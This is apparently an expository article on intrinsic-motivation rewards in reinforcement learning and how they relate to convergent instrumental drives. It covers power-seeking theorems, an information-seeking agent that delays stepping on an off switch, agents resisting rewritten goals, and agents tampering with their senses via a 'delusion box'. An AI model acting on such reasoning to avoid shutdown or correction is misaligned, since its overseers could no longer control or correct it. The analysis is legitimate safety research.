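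For years learning progress looked too expensive for large networks, since it means checking how much each new piece of data has improved the model. VIME, short for Variational Information Maximizing Exploration, gets round this by estimating the change in the agent's beliefs directly. Its world model is a *Bayesian neural network*, in which each connection has a bell curve of possible strengths instead of a single number. Wide curves mean that the network is unsure. After each action, the agent stores what happened and works out, with a single step of optimisation, how far the new experience would shift all those curves. The divergence between the new curves and the old ones is the information gain, and the agent's reward becomes

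$$r' = r + \eta\, D_{KL}\big[q(\theta;\phi_{t+1}) \,\|\, q(\theta;\phi_t)\big]$$

where $\phi$ holds the centres and widths of the curves and $\eta$ sets how strongly the agent wants to explore. The agent retrains the network at intervals on its stored experience, and any ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can then use the new reward. Houthooft and colleagues also show that, with a perfect approximation, Schmidhuber's compression progress is the same divergence with the old and new beliefs swapped. They tried both and noticed no real difference.

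Pathak and colleagues have a simpler way to tell ignorance from noise. They train five networks to predict what happens next, each with different starting weights and a different random sample of the agent's experience. The reward is the variance of their predictions. In unfamiliar territory the predictions differ because the networks haven't yet been trained on it. On static, all the networks learn to predict the average picture, so their predictions match even though they are wrong each time. In the example of the two coins, if one network predicts heads with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, the variance is 0.16. For the fair coin, both predict 0.5 and the variance is zero.

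They tested this on images of handwritten digits. An image of a 0 always led to another image of a 0, while an image of a 1 led to an image of any digit from 2 to 9 at random. Once the networks had seen enough examples, their disagreement fell to almost nothing for both 0s and 1s, but a reward for prediction error stayed higher for the 1s. In a version of the maze with the television, the disagreement agent did better than one rewarded for prediction error. Without the television, the two did about equally well.

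An agent can calculate the disagreement between its models' predictions before it acts, because the formula doesn't include what happens next. It can calculate prediction error only afterwards, so that reward sends it back to places that were novel when it visited them. Sekar and colleagues' system, Plan2Explore, uses disagreement to plan its exploration. It starts with a few random episodes, from which it learns a world model that compresses images into short internal states. Five small networks then learn to predict the next step from those states. The system trains an exploration policy entirely on imagined experience, with the networks' disagreement as the reward, then runs that policy in the real environment to collect better data for the next round. When it is given a task, it replaces the exploration reward with the task reward and trains a new policy in the same world model.

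Disagreement approximates information gain only if the noise has the same size everywhere. The noise term is then constant, so information gain depends only on the spread of the predictions. Sekar and colleagues acknowledge that where the noise varies, their reward measures only what the agent learns about averages. For example, an agent that is sure a thermometer is right on average, but unsure whether its readings are steady or jittery, would get no reward for finding out.

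The approach is still in use. *InDRiVE* (2025) uses disagreement to train a driving agent's world model without task reward, and *Learning to See through Action* (2026) uses a curiosity signal from a world model to guide a robot toward experiences that will improve its vision.

### Agents that want nothing but knowledge

All the systems so far either add a reward for learning to some other reward or use it to prepare for one. Laurent Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter have studied agents whose only reward is for learning. These *universal knowledge-seeking agents* are mathematical idealisations that start with a probability for every environment a computer program could produce, and update those probabilities on everything they observe. No real computer could run one exactly, but they show what an agent with knowledge as its final goal would do.

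*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes two knowledge-seeking agents. The entropy-seeking agent, which Orseau introduced in 2011, tries to maximise the entropy of what it observes. The information-seeking agent of Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) maximises expected information gain. In a world without randomness, $H(o \mid \theta)$ is zero, so surprise and information gain are equal at each step. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) reports that both agents are asymptotically optimal across all deterministic computable environments, meaning that in the long run each does as well as possible by its own standard. In a noisy world, the entropy-seeking agent attends to the noise instead of working out which world it is in. It has this noisy-television problem even when its reasoning is perfect, so better planning won't fix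 a reward for the wrong thing.

Most reinforcement-learning agents have to divide their time between exploring and using what they already know to get reward. A knowledge-seeking agent doesn't, because exploring is how it gets reward. *AIXIjs* mentions another advantage, which is that the designer doesn't have to invent a reward. Once someone has chosen the set of possible worlds and their starting probabilities, the amount of knowledge is an objective quantity. The reward still depends heavily on that choice, because the same observation can be very informative under some starting probabilities and uninformative under others.

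### Counting visits

The simplest substitute for information gain is a table of how often the agent has taken each action in each state. A well-studied rule from Strehl and Littman (2008) adds a bonus of

$$\frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N(s,a)}}$$

where $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the agent has taken action $a$ in state $s$, and $\beta$ sets the size. With $\beta = 1$, the bonus is 1 at a count of one, 0.5 at four and 0.1 at a hundred. The square root comes from statistics, since the uncertainty in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. Counting doesn't distinguish between the two coins, because each flip adds one to the count whether or not it teaches anything. But the agent does lose interest in both.

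Kolter and Ng showed in 2009 that a bonus that falls faster, capped at a multiple of $1/N$, can't guarantee near-optimal behaviour, because the agent may give up on an option after a run of bad luck. In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) proved that information gain, measured on a model of how often each state occurs, is never more than $1/N$. They concluded that an agent rewarded for its immediate information gain explores too little to guarantee near-optimal behaviour. This is a worst-case result, and such agents may still do well in practice, but it shows that the theoretically purest measure of learning isn't automatically the best reward.

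Tables of counts are useless when the agent almost never sees the same state twice. Houthooft and colleagues give the example of a simulated walking robot with 26 numbers for its state and action. Even with only ten rough settings for each number, the table would need $10^{26}$ entries. Bellemare and colleagues therefore infer a *pseudo-count* from a model that estimates how probable each image is. The agent looks up the model's probability for the current image, $\rho$, trains the model on that image once, and looks up the new probability, $\rho'$. It then asks how many earlier visits would explain the change. If the image had appeared $\hat{N}$ times out of $\hat{n}$, one more appearance would take the probability from $\hat{N}/\hat{n}$ to $(\hat{N}+1)/(\hat{n}+1)$. Solving the two equations gives

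$$\hat{N} = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho' - \rho}$$

For example, if the probability goes from 2 in 100 to 3 in 101, the formula gives a pseudo-count of 2. A model that generalises also assigns some probability to a new image if it has seen similar ones, so the pseudo-count of an image the agent has never seen can be above zero.

Bellemare and colleagues tested the method on the Atari game *Freeway*, in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero the first time, then grew roughly in proportion to the true count, but was only a fraction of its size. In their main experiments, the bonus for a pseudo-count of $\hat{N}$ was $0.05/\sqrt{\hat{N}+0.01}$, which is 0.5 for a completely new image and about 0.05 after one visit.

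*Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) replaces the earlier, simple image model with a neural network, and notes that the theory requires the model to learn more and more slowly. Otherwise the pseudo-counts stop growing. For example, if the model is a running average that always gives the latest image a weight of 1 per cent, the pseudo-count of something that takes up a tenth of the agent's time will never rise above about ten.

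### Prediction error in a better place

Other researchers kept prediction error and changed what the agent has to predict. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, start from an agent watching leaves in a breeze. If it has to predict every pixel, the leaves will hold its attention for good, though they make no difference to anything it does. Their *Intrinsic Curiosity Module* tries to filter them out with three networks. The first turns each image into a list of features, $\phi(s)$. The second, the inverse model, receives the features of two successive images and guesses which action the agent took in between. The third, the forward model, receives the present features and the action and predicts the next features. The intrinsic reward is the forward model's error:

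$$r^i_t = \frac{\eta}{2}\, \big\| \hat{\phi}(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \big\|^2$$

The feature network is trained only to guess the agent's actions. Leaves don't help with that, so training doesn't push the network to represent them, and they don't affect the reward.

The filter fails if the agent can change the television's picture. If pressing a button changes the picture, the change is good evidence that the agent pressed the button, so the static belongs in the features. Some of the agents that the television slowed down in the maze had features of this kind. The filter may also remove too much. Pathak and colleagues want it to keep things that affect the agent but that the agent can't control, such as another driver's car, but the guessing task doesn't require this.

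Random Network Distillation, introduced in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018), rewards novelty without predicting the future. It uses two networks. The *target* has fixed random weights and turns each observation into an arbitrary list of numbers. The *predictor* learns to produce the same numbers from the same observation. At each step, the bonus is the squared difference between the two networks' outputs for the agent's current observation. The predictor then trains on what the agent has seen. Its error falls on observations like those it has trained on and stays high on unfamiliar ones, so the error serves as a measure of novelty. Burda and colleagues confirmed this on handwritten digits, where the error on new examples of a digit was smaller when the training data contained more examples of it.

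"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" lists four sources of prediction error: too little data, randomness in what the network has to predict, a model too weak for the job, and training that fails to find the best fit. Only the first reflects novelty. The paper's method removes the second, because the target always gives the same output for the same input, and the third, because the designer can give the predictor a structure that can match the target. Neither coin would keep rewarding the agent, since the predictor has to learn only what heads and tails look like, not which comes next.

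A television with an endless supply of new pictures is different, because each picture really is new. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) compared a Random Network Distillation agent with one that learns by trying to reach a goal, in a grid with a noisy television in one room. The distillation agent spent roughly two to four times as long in that room, but its success rate fell by only about 11 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for the goal-reaching agent.

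Later attempts to deal with noise tend to return to measuring improvement or change the target of curiosity again. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) monitors learning progress and distinguishes a television that is already on from one the agent can switch on. *Learning to Explore in Diverse Reward Settings via Temporal-Difference-Error Maximization* (2025) sends the agent where its estimates of future task reward are most wrong. Static alone does not attract this agent, but the paper acknowledges that the agent could get stuck on a reward that varies at random, and that the method roughly doubles the computation required.

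### Why the bonus fades

Except for prediction error on noise, all these rewards eventually dwindle. The agent with the second coin can expect to earn at most one bit from it, however long it runs, because its initial uncertainty about the bias is one bit. In general, an ideal learner's expected information gains add up to no more than the entropy of its initial beliefs. A count bonus never reaches zero, but it becomes negligible with enough visits. Burda and colleagues saw a novelty reward dwindle when they tested Random Network Distillation in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game full of traps, keys and locked doors. An agent rewarded only with the bonus scored best when it interacted with objects in the game, but it stopped doing so once the interactions became repetitive.

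Under empowerment, by contrast, a cell in the open grid is worth as much on the robot's thousandth visit as on its first. An agent that earns both task reward and empowerment will therefore keep trading one off against the other for as long as it runs. A novelty bonus is a temporary incentive. It matters a great deal early in training, when the agent knows little, and then fades, leaving the task reward to drive the agent's behavior.

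The bonus fades for a particular place or fact, but the agent is still rewarded for anything new. If somebody opens a new wing of the building, the bonus comes back, and in a large enough world the agent may never run out of new things. VIME and Random Network Distillation also divide the bonus by a running measure of its recent size to keep its scale steady for the learning algorithm. This scaling can offset the fading.

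The bonus often fades before the agent has finished exploring. In a building with two long corridors, an agent might explore half of the left one, go back to the entrance and try the right one. By the time it has finished there, the first half of the left corridor is familiar and earns no bonus, so the agent has no incentive to walk through it to the unexplored half.

*Episodic novelty* deals with this by giving the agent a second memory that is wiped at the start of each episode. A state earns a bonus if it is unlike anything the agent has seen since the episode began, so the agent is rewarded for walking down the left corridor again in each new episode. Never Give Up, a DeepMind system from 2020, multiplies an episodic bonus by one from Random Network Distillation that fades more slowly. It keeps this multiplier from dropping below one, so the combined bonus is never smaller than the episodic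 bonus. E3B, a later method, extends episodic bonuses to worlds where no two observations are quite the same.

*Go-Explore*, by Ecoffet and colleagues, solves the corridor problem more directly. The agent keeps an archive of the states it has reached and how it got to each one. It picks a promising state, often one it has seldom visited, returns there without exploring on the way, and then explores from there. It adds any new states to the archive. This works best in a simulator that can reload a saved position; elsewhere the agent has to learn how to get back. *Intelligent Go-Explore* (2024) uses a large pretrained model, instead of the original's hand-written rules, to choose which state to return to.

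Later papers have also tried to fix problems with Random Network Distillation. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) argues that the method's signal disappears once the predictor has adapted and that the target must be carefully initialised, so it trains the target as well. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) draws the target's outputs from a normal distribution. According to the paper, this makes the bonus more consistent and makes it possible to analyse precisely how the bonus shrinks.

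*Learning to Solve Tasks with Exploring Prior Behaviours* (2023) instead adds an *impact* reward for actions that greatly change the agent's situation. This reward doesn't vanish as situations become familiar, so the agent keeps exploring after its curiosity bonus has gone. The agent also keeps earning reward for large changes after it has learned the task, whether or not the task requires them.

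## Where these rewards match the convergent drives and where they differ

Convergent drives help with many different final goals, but empowerment and information gain are defined without reference to any final goal. The measure POWER averages over final goals, and Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) use it in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* to prove that most goals favour keeping options open.

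### POWER, an average over goals

Start with a state $s$ and a probability distribution $D$ over the reward functions an agent might have. For each reward function $R$, let $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ be the return from $s$ under the best possible policy. Then

$$\text{POWER}_D(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim D}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

Turner and colleagues subtract $R(s)$ because the agent is already in $s$ and can no longer affect that reward. The fraction in front converts the discounted total into a per-step average, which stays finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

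Suppose a robot must go through one of two doors, each of which locks behind it. The left room has three charging docks and the right room has one. The robot picks a dock and stays there for good. Each dock's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. The best of $k$ such numbers averages $k/(k+1)$.

| | Room with three docks | Room with one dock |
|---|---|---|
| POWER (expected best reward) | 0.75 | 0.5 |
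| Empowerment (bits) | 1.58 | 0 |
| Chance that the room holds the best dock of all | 3 in 4 | 1 in 4 |

A robot that has to choose a door before learning its rewards expects 0.25 more reward from going left. A robot that already knows its rewards can go straight to the best of the four docks, for an average reward of 0.8. If it always goes left instead, because it also values options for their own sake, it averages 0.75. The average loss of 0.05 comes entirely from the one case in four where the best dock is on the right.

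POWER and empowerment agree here because the docks' rewards are independent. If the three docks on the left always had the same reward as each other, POWER would be 0.5 in both rooms, and each room would be better half the time, but empowerment on the left would still be 1.58 bits.

### Why more options suit most goals

The three-to-one odds don't depend on the uniform distribution. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the docks in 24 ways, and in 18 of these the highest reward is on the left.

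The general proof starts with any assignment of rewards that makes the right-hand room better. Swapping the reward at that room's dock with the reward at one particular dock on the left produces an assignment that makes the left-hand room better. Different assignments stay different after the swap, so those that favour the right can't outnumber those that favour the left. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote among all the reshufflings of a reward function, which the side with more options cannot lose.

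The swap works only if everything the agent could do on one side has a counterpart on the other, and if the agent has no other way into either side. Few realistic environments meet these conditions. Turner and colleagues also prove a less restrictive version for agents that maximise only their average reward over an unlimited future. For these agents, only the places where they can end up matter. A state that the agent can never leave is a single ending, so if at least two others are available, it is optimal under most reward functions to end up somewhere else. In Pac-Man, being caught by a ghost leads to one frozen "game over" screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of endings within reach. Staying alive is therefore optimal under most reward functions on Pac-Man's screens, even though most of these functions are nothing like the game's score.

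These results apply to optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can observe completely. They also count every reshuffling of the rewards equally, though Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some may be more likely than others in practice. Turner and colleagues also conjecture that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

An action can also lead to more POWER and still be wrong for most goals. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) gives an example with uniform rewards and a very patient agent. Going north keeps three end states open, while going north-east keeps only two of the same three, so POWER is 0.75 to the north and 0.67 to the north-east. But north is a detour unless the third end state is the best one, so north-east is better for two goals in three. North is still better on average because patient agents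 lose almost nothing by the detour, while agents that want the third state gain a lot.

### Where POWER and empowerment disagree

Turner also describes two worlds that have the same empowerment but different POWER. In a simplified version, an agent first enters one of two rooms and then leaves by one of two exits. In the first world, the left room leads only to the left exit and the right room only to the right exit. In the second world, each room leads to both exits. In both worlds, the agent can reach two places after one step and two after two steps, so its empowerment is 1 bit at either horizon.

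If the left room and the right exit each hold a reward of 1, the agent can collect both only in the second world. With independent uniform rewards in all four places, its best total averages 1.33 in the second world and 1.23 in the first. Empowerment doesn't capture this difference because it counts only final positions. Turner notes that one could adjust it to cover whole paths, which would give 2 bits in the second world and 1 in the first.

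POWER and empowerment also differ in how much they change when an agent leaves a corner. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move reliably between two states in one step, their POWER differs by at most $1-\gamma$ when rewards lie between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the POWER of a corner of the open grid is therefore within 0.01 of that of the cell next to it. Two-step empowerment rises from 2.58 bits in the corner to 3.00 in that neighboring cell. Leaving a corner is hardly a convergent drive for a patient agent that can walk out at any time, but a short-horizon empowerment reward is higher at every step the agent spends outside the corner.

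### Survival

The table compares three kinds of intrinsic reward with the convergent drives. It covers only what each kind directly rewards, because an agent with any of these rewards as its final goal could also have instrumental reasons to act on the drives.

| Drive | Empowerment | Information gain | Count bonus or prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | Pays for it, if the agent's model includes what would end it | No direct payment, but a dead agent learns nothing more | Can pay for a first visit to a fatal state |
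| Resources | Pays for those that widen the agent's control within the horizon | Pays for finding out about them, not for having them | Pays while they are new |
| Knowledge | Doesn't pay for learning | Pays for all of it, useful or not | Pays for it roughly, and sometimes for noise |
| Self-improvement | Pays for new limbs or sensors, not for better planning | Pays for a better model of the world | Prediction error pays a worse predictor more |
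| Keeping the same goals | Indifferent | Indifferent | Indifferent |

Empowerment comes closest to the survival drive, because a dead agent has no empowerment. An agent that seeks information has a reason to survive only while there is enough left to learn. Suppose it thinks a plate on the floor is equally likely to be an off switch or an ordinary tile. Stepping on the plate would give it 1 bit of information (counting the moment of shutdown as an observation). If the rest of the building holds 20 bits, stepping on the plate first gives an expected $1 + 0.5 \times 20 = 11$ bits, and leaving it until last gives 21. Without discounting, the agent will avoid the plate until it has learned everything else, and then step on it.

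A count bonus can be more dangerous to the agent because it is highest for states the agent has never visited, including any that would kill it. This problem is easy to miss in video games because the agent gets another life. Turner and colleagues also mention that staying alive in Atari games serves curiosity.

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020), Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Marcus Hutter prove that exploration can conflict with self-preservation. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, its performance eventually approaches the best still possible from its current position. To guarantee this, it can never permanently rule out that something untried would be far better, so it must keep trying everything within its power. If some of those things are fatal, the agent will, with probability 1, end up either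 destroyed or too incapacitated to bring the fatal event about. The theorem assumes, roughly, that the true environment never becomes so good that no improvement is left to look for. A dead agent still counts as optimal under this definition, because nothing better is possible from that point on.

The "curiosity" in the title means a commitment to test everything, which is stronger than a bonus that fades. An agent with a fading bonus may stop exploring before it reaches the trap, but then it loses the guarantee of finding the best policy. Much of reinforcement-learning theory avoids this dilemma by assuming that an agent can recover from any mistake. Cohen, Catt and Hutter instead propose an agent that explores by handing control to a mentor, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. This agent is only guaranteed to do at least about as well as the mentor.

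### Resources, knowledge and self-improvement

Resources increase empowerment if they let the agent bring about more outcomes it can tell apart, as the pushable box did on the grid. Money the agent cannot spend within the horizon adds nothing. Empowerment grows with the logarithm of the number of equally reliable outcomes, so doubling that number always adds one bit. By contrast, an agent that wants paperclips values each extra tonne of steel as much as the last, because each makes the same number of clips. Novelty rewards differ even more from the resource drive, since a tenth identical tonne is no longer new.

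Information gain is the obvious match for the convergent drive to acquire knowledge, but that drive extends only to facts that could affect a decision. An agent rewarded for information gain will work as hard to learn one bit about the number of tiles in an empty room as one bit about where the food is.

Empowerment, by contrast, depends on what the agent's actions could achieve, whether or not the agent knows how to achieve it. POWER has the same weakness, which Turner illustrates with the lottery. Some sequence of actions would have you pick the winning ticket, but it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win. His formal example is a world with five end states and $10^{10^{10}}$ actions. Three end states are easy to find, but each of the other two requires one particular action, so an agent learning by trial and error would almost certainly never reach them.

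Turner therefore defines a bounded version of POWER, which replaces the optimal policy with the best one the agent knows. With uniform rewards, its value is 0.5 for an agent that still acts at random, 0.75 once the agent can reach the three easy end states, and about 0.83 when it can reach all five. Empowerment, calculated from the true workings of the world, stays at $\log_2 5$, or 2.32 bits. Unlike empowerment, the bounded version reflects two of the drives, learning how the world works and becoming better at planning.

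A reward for learning progress is the closest of these rewards to the drive to self-improvement, because it rewards the agent when its predictions improve. A reward for prediction error, by contrast, would give an agent that could influence its own learning algorithm a reason to keep that algorithm bad. Similarly, an agent with a count bonus could make everything new again by erasing its memory. Agents in the usual experiments can't do either, but the drive to self-improvement concerns agents that can modify themselves.

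### Keeping one's goals, and not fooling oneself

None of these rewards directly rewards an agent for keeping the same goals. An agent that only moves to the neighbouring state with the highest empowerment would have no reason to resist having its goals rewritten, because a state's empowerment doesn't depend on the agent's goals. An agent that plans further ahead would have a reason to resist, since a successor with other goals might move into states with few options. Any far-sighted agent has this same instrumental reason, whether or not its reward is empowerment.

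A related danger is that an agent keeps its goal but satisfies it by tampering with its own senses. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau examined this in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They imagined idealised agents that could program a "delusion box", a device between the world and their sensors, to show them anything. They also let the environment read and change an agent's code, so that the agent could in effect die.

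"Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents" compares four agents, each with access to a "delusion box" that lets it change what it observes. The reinforcement-learning agent uses the box to show itself the maximum reward. After that, it only cares about keeping its code from being altered, so under reasonable conditions it behaves exactly like an agent whose sole aim is to survive. The goal-seeking agent, whose goal is a certain pattern of observations, uses the box to produce that pattern, and the prediction-seeking agent uses it to make its observations easy to predict. Only the knowledge-seeking agent has no use for the box, because it can't learn anything new from observations it programmed itself.

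This is an advantage for knowledge as a final goal, though it depends on how the reward measures knowledge. A box full of random static would still attract an agent rewarded for surprise, as the noisy television does. Ring and Orseau did not include empowerment, but its definition suggests that an agent seeking it would do badly. If the agent had enough distinct action sequences, a box that let it choose every pixel of a 20-by-20 black-and-white image could give it up to 400 bits of empowerment but no control over anything outside the box.

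### Does a universal agent maximise empowerment?

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that empowerment is already part of what an ideal reward-maximiser does, whereas so far it has been either a reward that a designer adds or a means to something else. They start from AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of a universal agent, which gives a probability to every computable environment and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI would have to search every possible future. A later variant, Self-AIXI, avoids this search by predicting its own future actions with a mixture of policies, $\zeta$, which it updates as it learns.

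Hayashi and Takahashi consider a term in Self-AIXI's objective that measures how far $\zeta$ is from the optimal policy $\pi^*$. They then derive an equation for the next $k$ steps, which in simplified form is

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{variational}} = \mathcal{I} - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{k-1} D_{KL}(\pi^*_i \,\|\, \zeta_i)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{I}$ is ordinary empowerment, and variational empowerment is the lower bound on it given by a learned decoder. As the agent learns, $\zeta$ approaches $\pi^*$, the sum shrinks to zero, and the bound reaches its maximum. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that an agent may seek power because of an intrinsic drive, not only because power helps it get reward.

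Hayashi and Takahashi assume that the true environment is among those the agent considers, that computation and memory are unlimited, and that the agent can approximate empowerment. They report no experiments. Their derivation also treats the optimal policy as the correct output of the decoder, which estimates how likely each action was given what happened afterwards. In general, the two differ. They describe the extra term as an established part of Self-AIXI, but also say that the original agent is the case in which the term's weight is zero.

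Even if one accepts all this, the equation doesn't support the conclusion about power. Learning closes the gap between the bound and $\mathcal{I}$, but it doesn't move the agent to a state with a higher $\mathcal{I}$. An agent in a dead end with nothing to choose between can have a perfect $\zeta$, and so reach the maximum, while its empowerment is zero. A universal agent may well prefer states with more options, but it would do so for the usual instrumental reason.

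### Can options be ranked without knowing the goal?

In Tarsney's framework, a position gives an agent more power if it lets the agent bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes. Some drives fit this definition well. Survival takes no option away if a surviving agent can produce the same result as a dead one by doing nothing. Free information takes none away either, because the agent can always ignore what it learns. In such cases, an agent with randomly chosen goals is at least as likely to take the more powerful option as the less powerful one, and it may give something up or accept some risk to get it.

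Most real choices close off some possibilities and open others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions can predict which one a randomly chosen agent is more likely to prefer. His proof uses a choice between two options. With ten possible outcomes, the first option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/4 and leaves each of the others at 1/12. An agent that only wants to avoid one disaster should take the first option, because the second leaves a 1 in 12 chance of that disaster. An agent that only wants one particular outcome should take the second, which gives it a 1 in 4 chance instead of 1 in 9.

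This result applies to empowerment, which gives every position a number and so ranks them all. In the ten-outcome case, the first option has slightly more empowerment than the second, 0.15 bits compared with 0.13. An agent rewarded for empowerment would choose the first option even if the goal it later received made the second more than twice as good. POWER avoids this problem only because someone has already specified a distribution of goals. Tarsney's exception for near-absolute power follows from the same reasoning, since an agent that can bring about almost any outcome has little to gain from any other position, whatever its goal.

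### From useful to pursued

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to a different step in Bostrom's convergence thesis, the one from the claim that certain things would help with many goals to the claim that many agents will pursue them. Thorstad accepts that money would help with many of his goals, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He mainly targets the stronger claim that many agents would pursue power even if doing so permanently disempowered humanity, and he argues that neither informal arguments nor the theorems establish it.

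He also thinks that counting reshuffled reward functions tells us little about any particular agent. One could reshuffle the values of someone who helps an old lady across the street so that robbing her ranked highest. But it isn't luck that this person is not a robber, because upbringing and moral learning made the reshuffled values unlikely. A trained agent's goals likewise depend on its training, which the theorems don't model.

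This seems right about what the theorems prove, but there are two partial replies. Turner's thesis extends the results from optimal policies to many other ways of making decisions, provided that changing some parameter can redirect them to other goals. He argues that useful training methods often meet this condition. Tarsney grants that an agent might be averse to power in itself, but someone who knows nothing about the agent's goals has no reason to think aversion more likely than attraction, so on balance the prediction still leans towards power. Both replies are strongest when little is known about the agent, and the counting matters less as its designers learn more about how training shaped its goals.

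Thorstad's other main argument is a thought experiment that replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent can move from any state to any other in one step but can never leave. Each state is some harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. By the theorems' standard, Dreamland offers more options than the outside world, so most reward functions should favour entering it. If agents would enter, designers have an easy way to make them harmless. If they wouldn't, because the states in Dreamland are so similar, then counting states is a poor guide to behaviour, and the argument that agents would avoid shutdown depends on counting states.

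The second answer is more plausible for most agents, and POWER can accommodate it. If the chosen reward distribution gives all of Dreamland's states nearly the same reward, Dreamland's POWER is low, as with the three identical docks. But the conclusion then depends on knowing something about the agent's goals. Empowerment can't be adjusted this way. If Dreamland has 1,024 states that the agent can tell apart, its empowerment is 10 bits at every step, and an agent rewarded only for empowerment would walk in and stay unless it could get more than that outside.

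## What an exploration bonus adds to performance on a set task

The robot in the corridor was only two steps from its reward. Exploration gets much harder when a task gives no reward until the agent has taken many correct actions in a row.

Suppose a lock has two buttons and opens after the right sequence of ten presses. A display counts the correct presses so far, and a wrong press ends the attempt. The agent earns 1 for opening the lock and 0 otherwise. If it presses at random, each attempt succeeds with probability $1/2^{10}$, or 1 in 1,024. Every attempt before the first success earns zero, so an agent that learns only from reward learns no more from a nearly correct sequence than from one that failed at the first press.

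If the agent also gets a bonus for reaching numbers it has seldom seen on the display, it earns a reward for the first correct press, which takes the display from 0 to 1. It learns to repeat that press, and then one correct guess takes the display to 2. An agent that remembered every wrong press would make at most one mistake at each step, so it would open the lock within 11 attempts, and in 6 on average. A real learner is slower, but even if it took 20 attempts to learn each press, it would need only about 200. Adding an eleventh press would double the random agent's average to 2,048 attempts, but would add only 20 attempts for the agent with the bonus.

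This depends on the display. If the lock gave no sign of progress and checked the sequence only after the tenth press, every wrong sequence would be as new to the agent as the right one. The bonus would then do little more than stop the agent from repeating itself, which roughly halves the average number of attempts. If the lock gave a small reward for each correct press, the agent wouldn't need a bonus. A bonus helps when rewards are rare and unfamiliar states tend to lie on the way to them.

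### Montezuma's Revenge

Most of the evidence comes from Atari games, where capability means the game score. The usual baseline explores with a rule called *ε-greedy*. The agent acts at random with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action that looks best. This works well when rewards are frequent. *Montezuma's Revenge* is much more like the lock, because rewards are rare. Its first level has 24 rooms, and according to Burda and colleagues, random play typically takes a few hundred thousand steps to reach the key in the first room and a few million to get out of that room.

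*Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* (2015) tested exploration bonuses on 14 games. Agents with bonuses learned significantly faster than ε-greedy agents, but in *Q\*bert* they ended with a lower score. The predictor behind the bonus could not adapt quickly to a dramatic change in the game, so almost every state earned about the same bonus.

An exploration bonus based on pseudo-counts brought the first large gain on *Montezuma's Revenge*. Bellemare and colleagues' agent consistently got through 15 rooms within 50 million frames (single screen images). One run consistently scored 6,600 points by 100 million frames, while most previously published agents averaged close to zero. The researchers also added the bonus to a different learning algorithm and trained it on 60 games. The algorithm failed to do clearly better than random play on 15 of them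 without the bonus and on 10 with it.

Random Network Distillation went further in *Montezuma's Revenge*, using far more data. After 1.97 billion frames, the agent averaged 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without a bonus and 4,753 for an average human player. One longer run visited all 24 rooms of the first level and completed it. The bonus also raised the score in *Venture* from 0 to 1,859 and in *Private Eye* from 105 to 8,666, though humans average 69,571 in *Private Eye*. It made little difference in *Gravitar* or *Solaris*, and the agent found no positive reward in *Pitfall!* with or without the bonus.

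Performance depended heavily on the kind of bonus. When Burda and colleagues kept everything else the same but rewarded errors in predicting the next observation, the agent scored 400 in *Montezuma's Revenge*, worse than with no bonus. It kept going back and forth between two rooms. The simulator sometimes repeated the agent's last action at random, so the agent could never predict which side of the doorway it would end up on, and the doorway acted as an unintended noisy television.

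Even with the better bonus, the agent did not solve the level reliably. The level has four keys and six doors, and each key can open any door but works only once. The last two doors block the way to the end, so the agent has to leave two easier doors shut, although opening them would earn points immediately. The bonus did not reward saving keys enough. In the lock example, every new state is a step towards the reward, but here an agent that opens each new door it reaches runs out of keys.

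### Never Give Up and Agent57

In *Never Give Up*, Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020) used an exploration bonus that lasts but can be switched off. Their agent trains 32 policies in a single network. Each policy maximises the task reward plus the bonus multiplied by its own weight, which is between 0 and 0.3. The policies share what the network learns, but the reported scores come from the policy with weight 0, which maximises the task reward alone.

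The table compares this agent with the same base agent without a bonus and with a version that uses Random Network Distillation. Each agent trained for 35 billion frames. Scores are in thousands.

| Game | Average human | No bonus | Random Network Distillation | Never Give Up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 4.8 | 2.3 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| *Pitfall!* | 6.5 | 0 | 0 | 8.4 |
| *Private Eye* | 69.6 | 32.5 | 19.5 | 100.0 |
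| *Gravitar* | 3.4 | 13.3 | 15.6 | 14.1 |
| *Venture* | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| *Solaris* | 12.3 | 6.0 | 4.3 | 4.9 |

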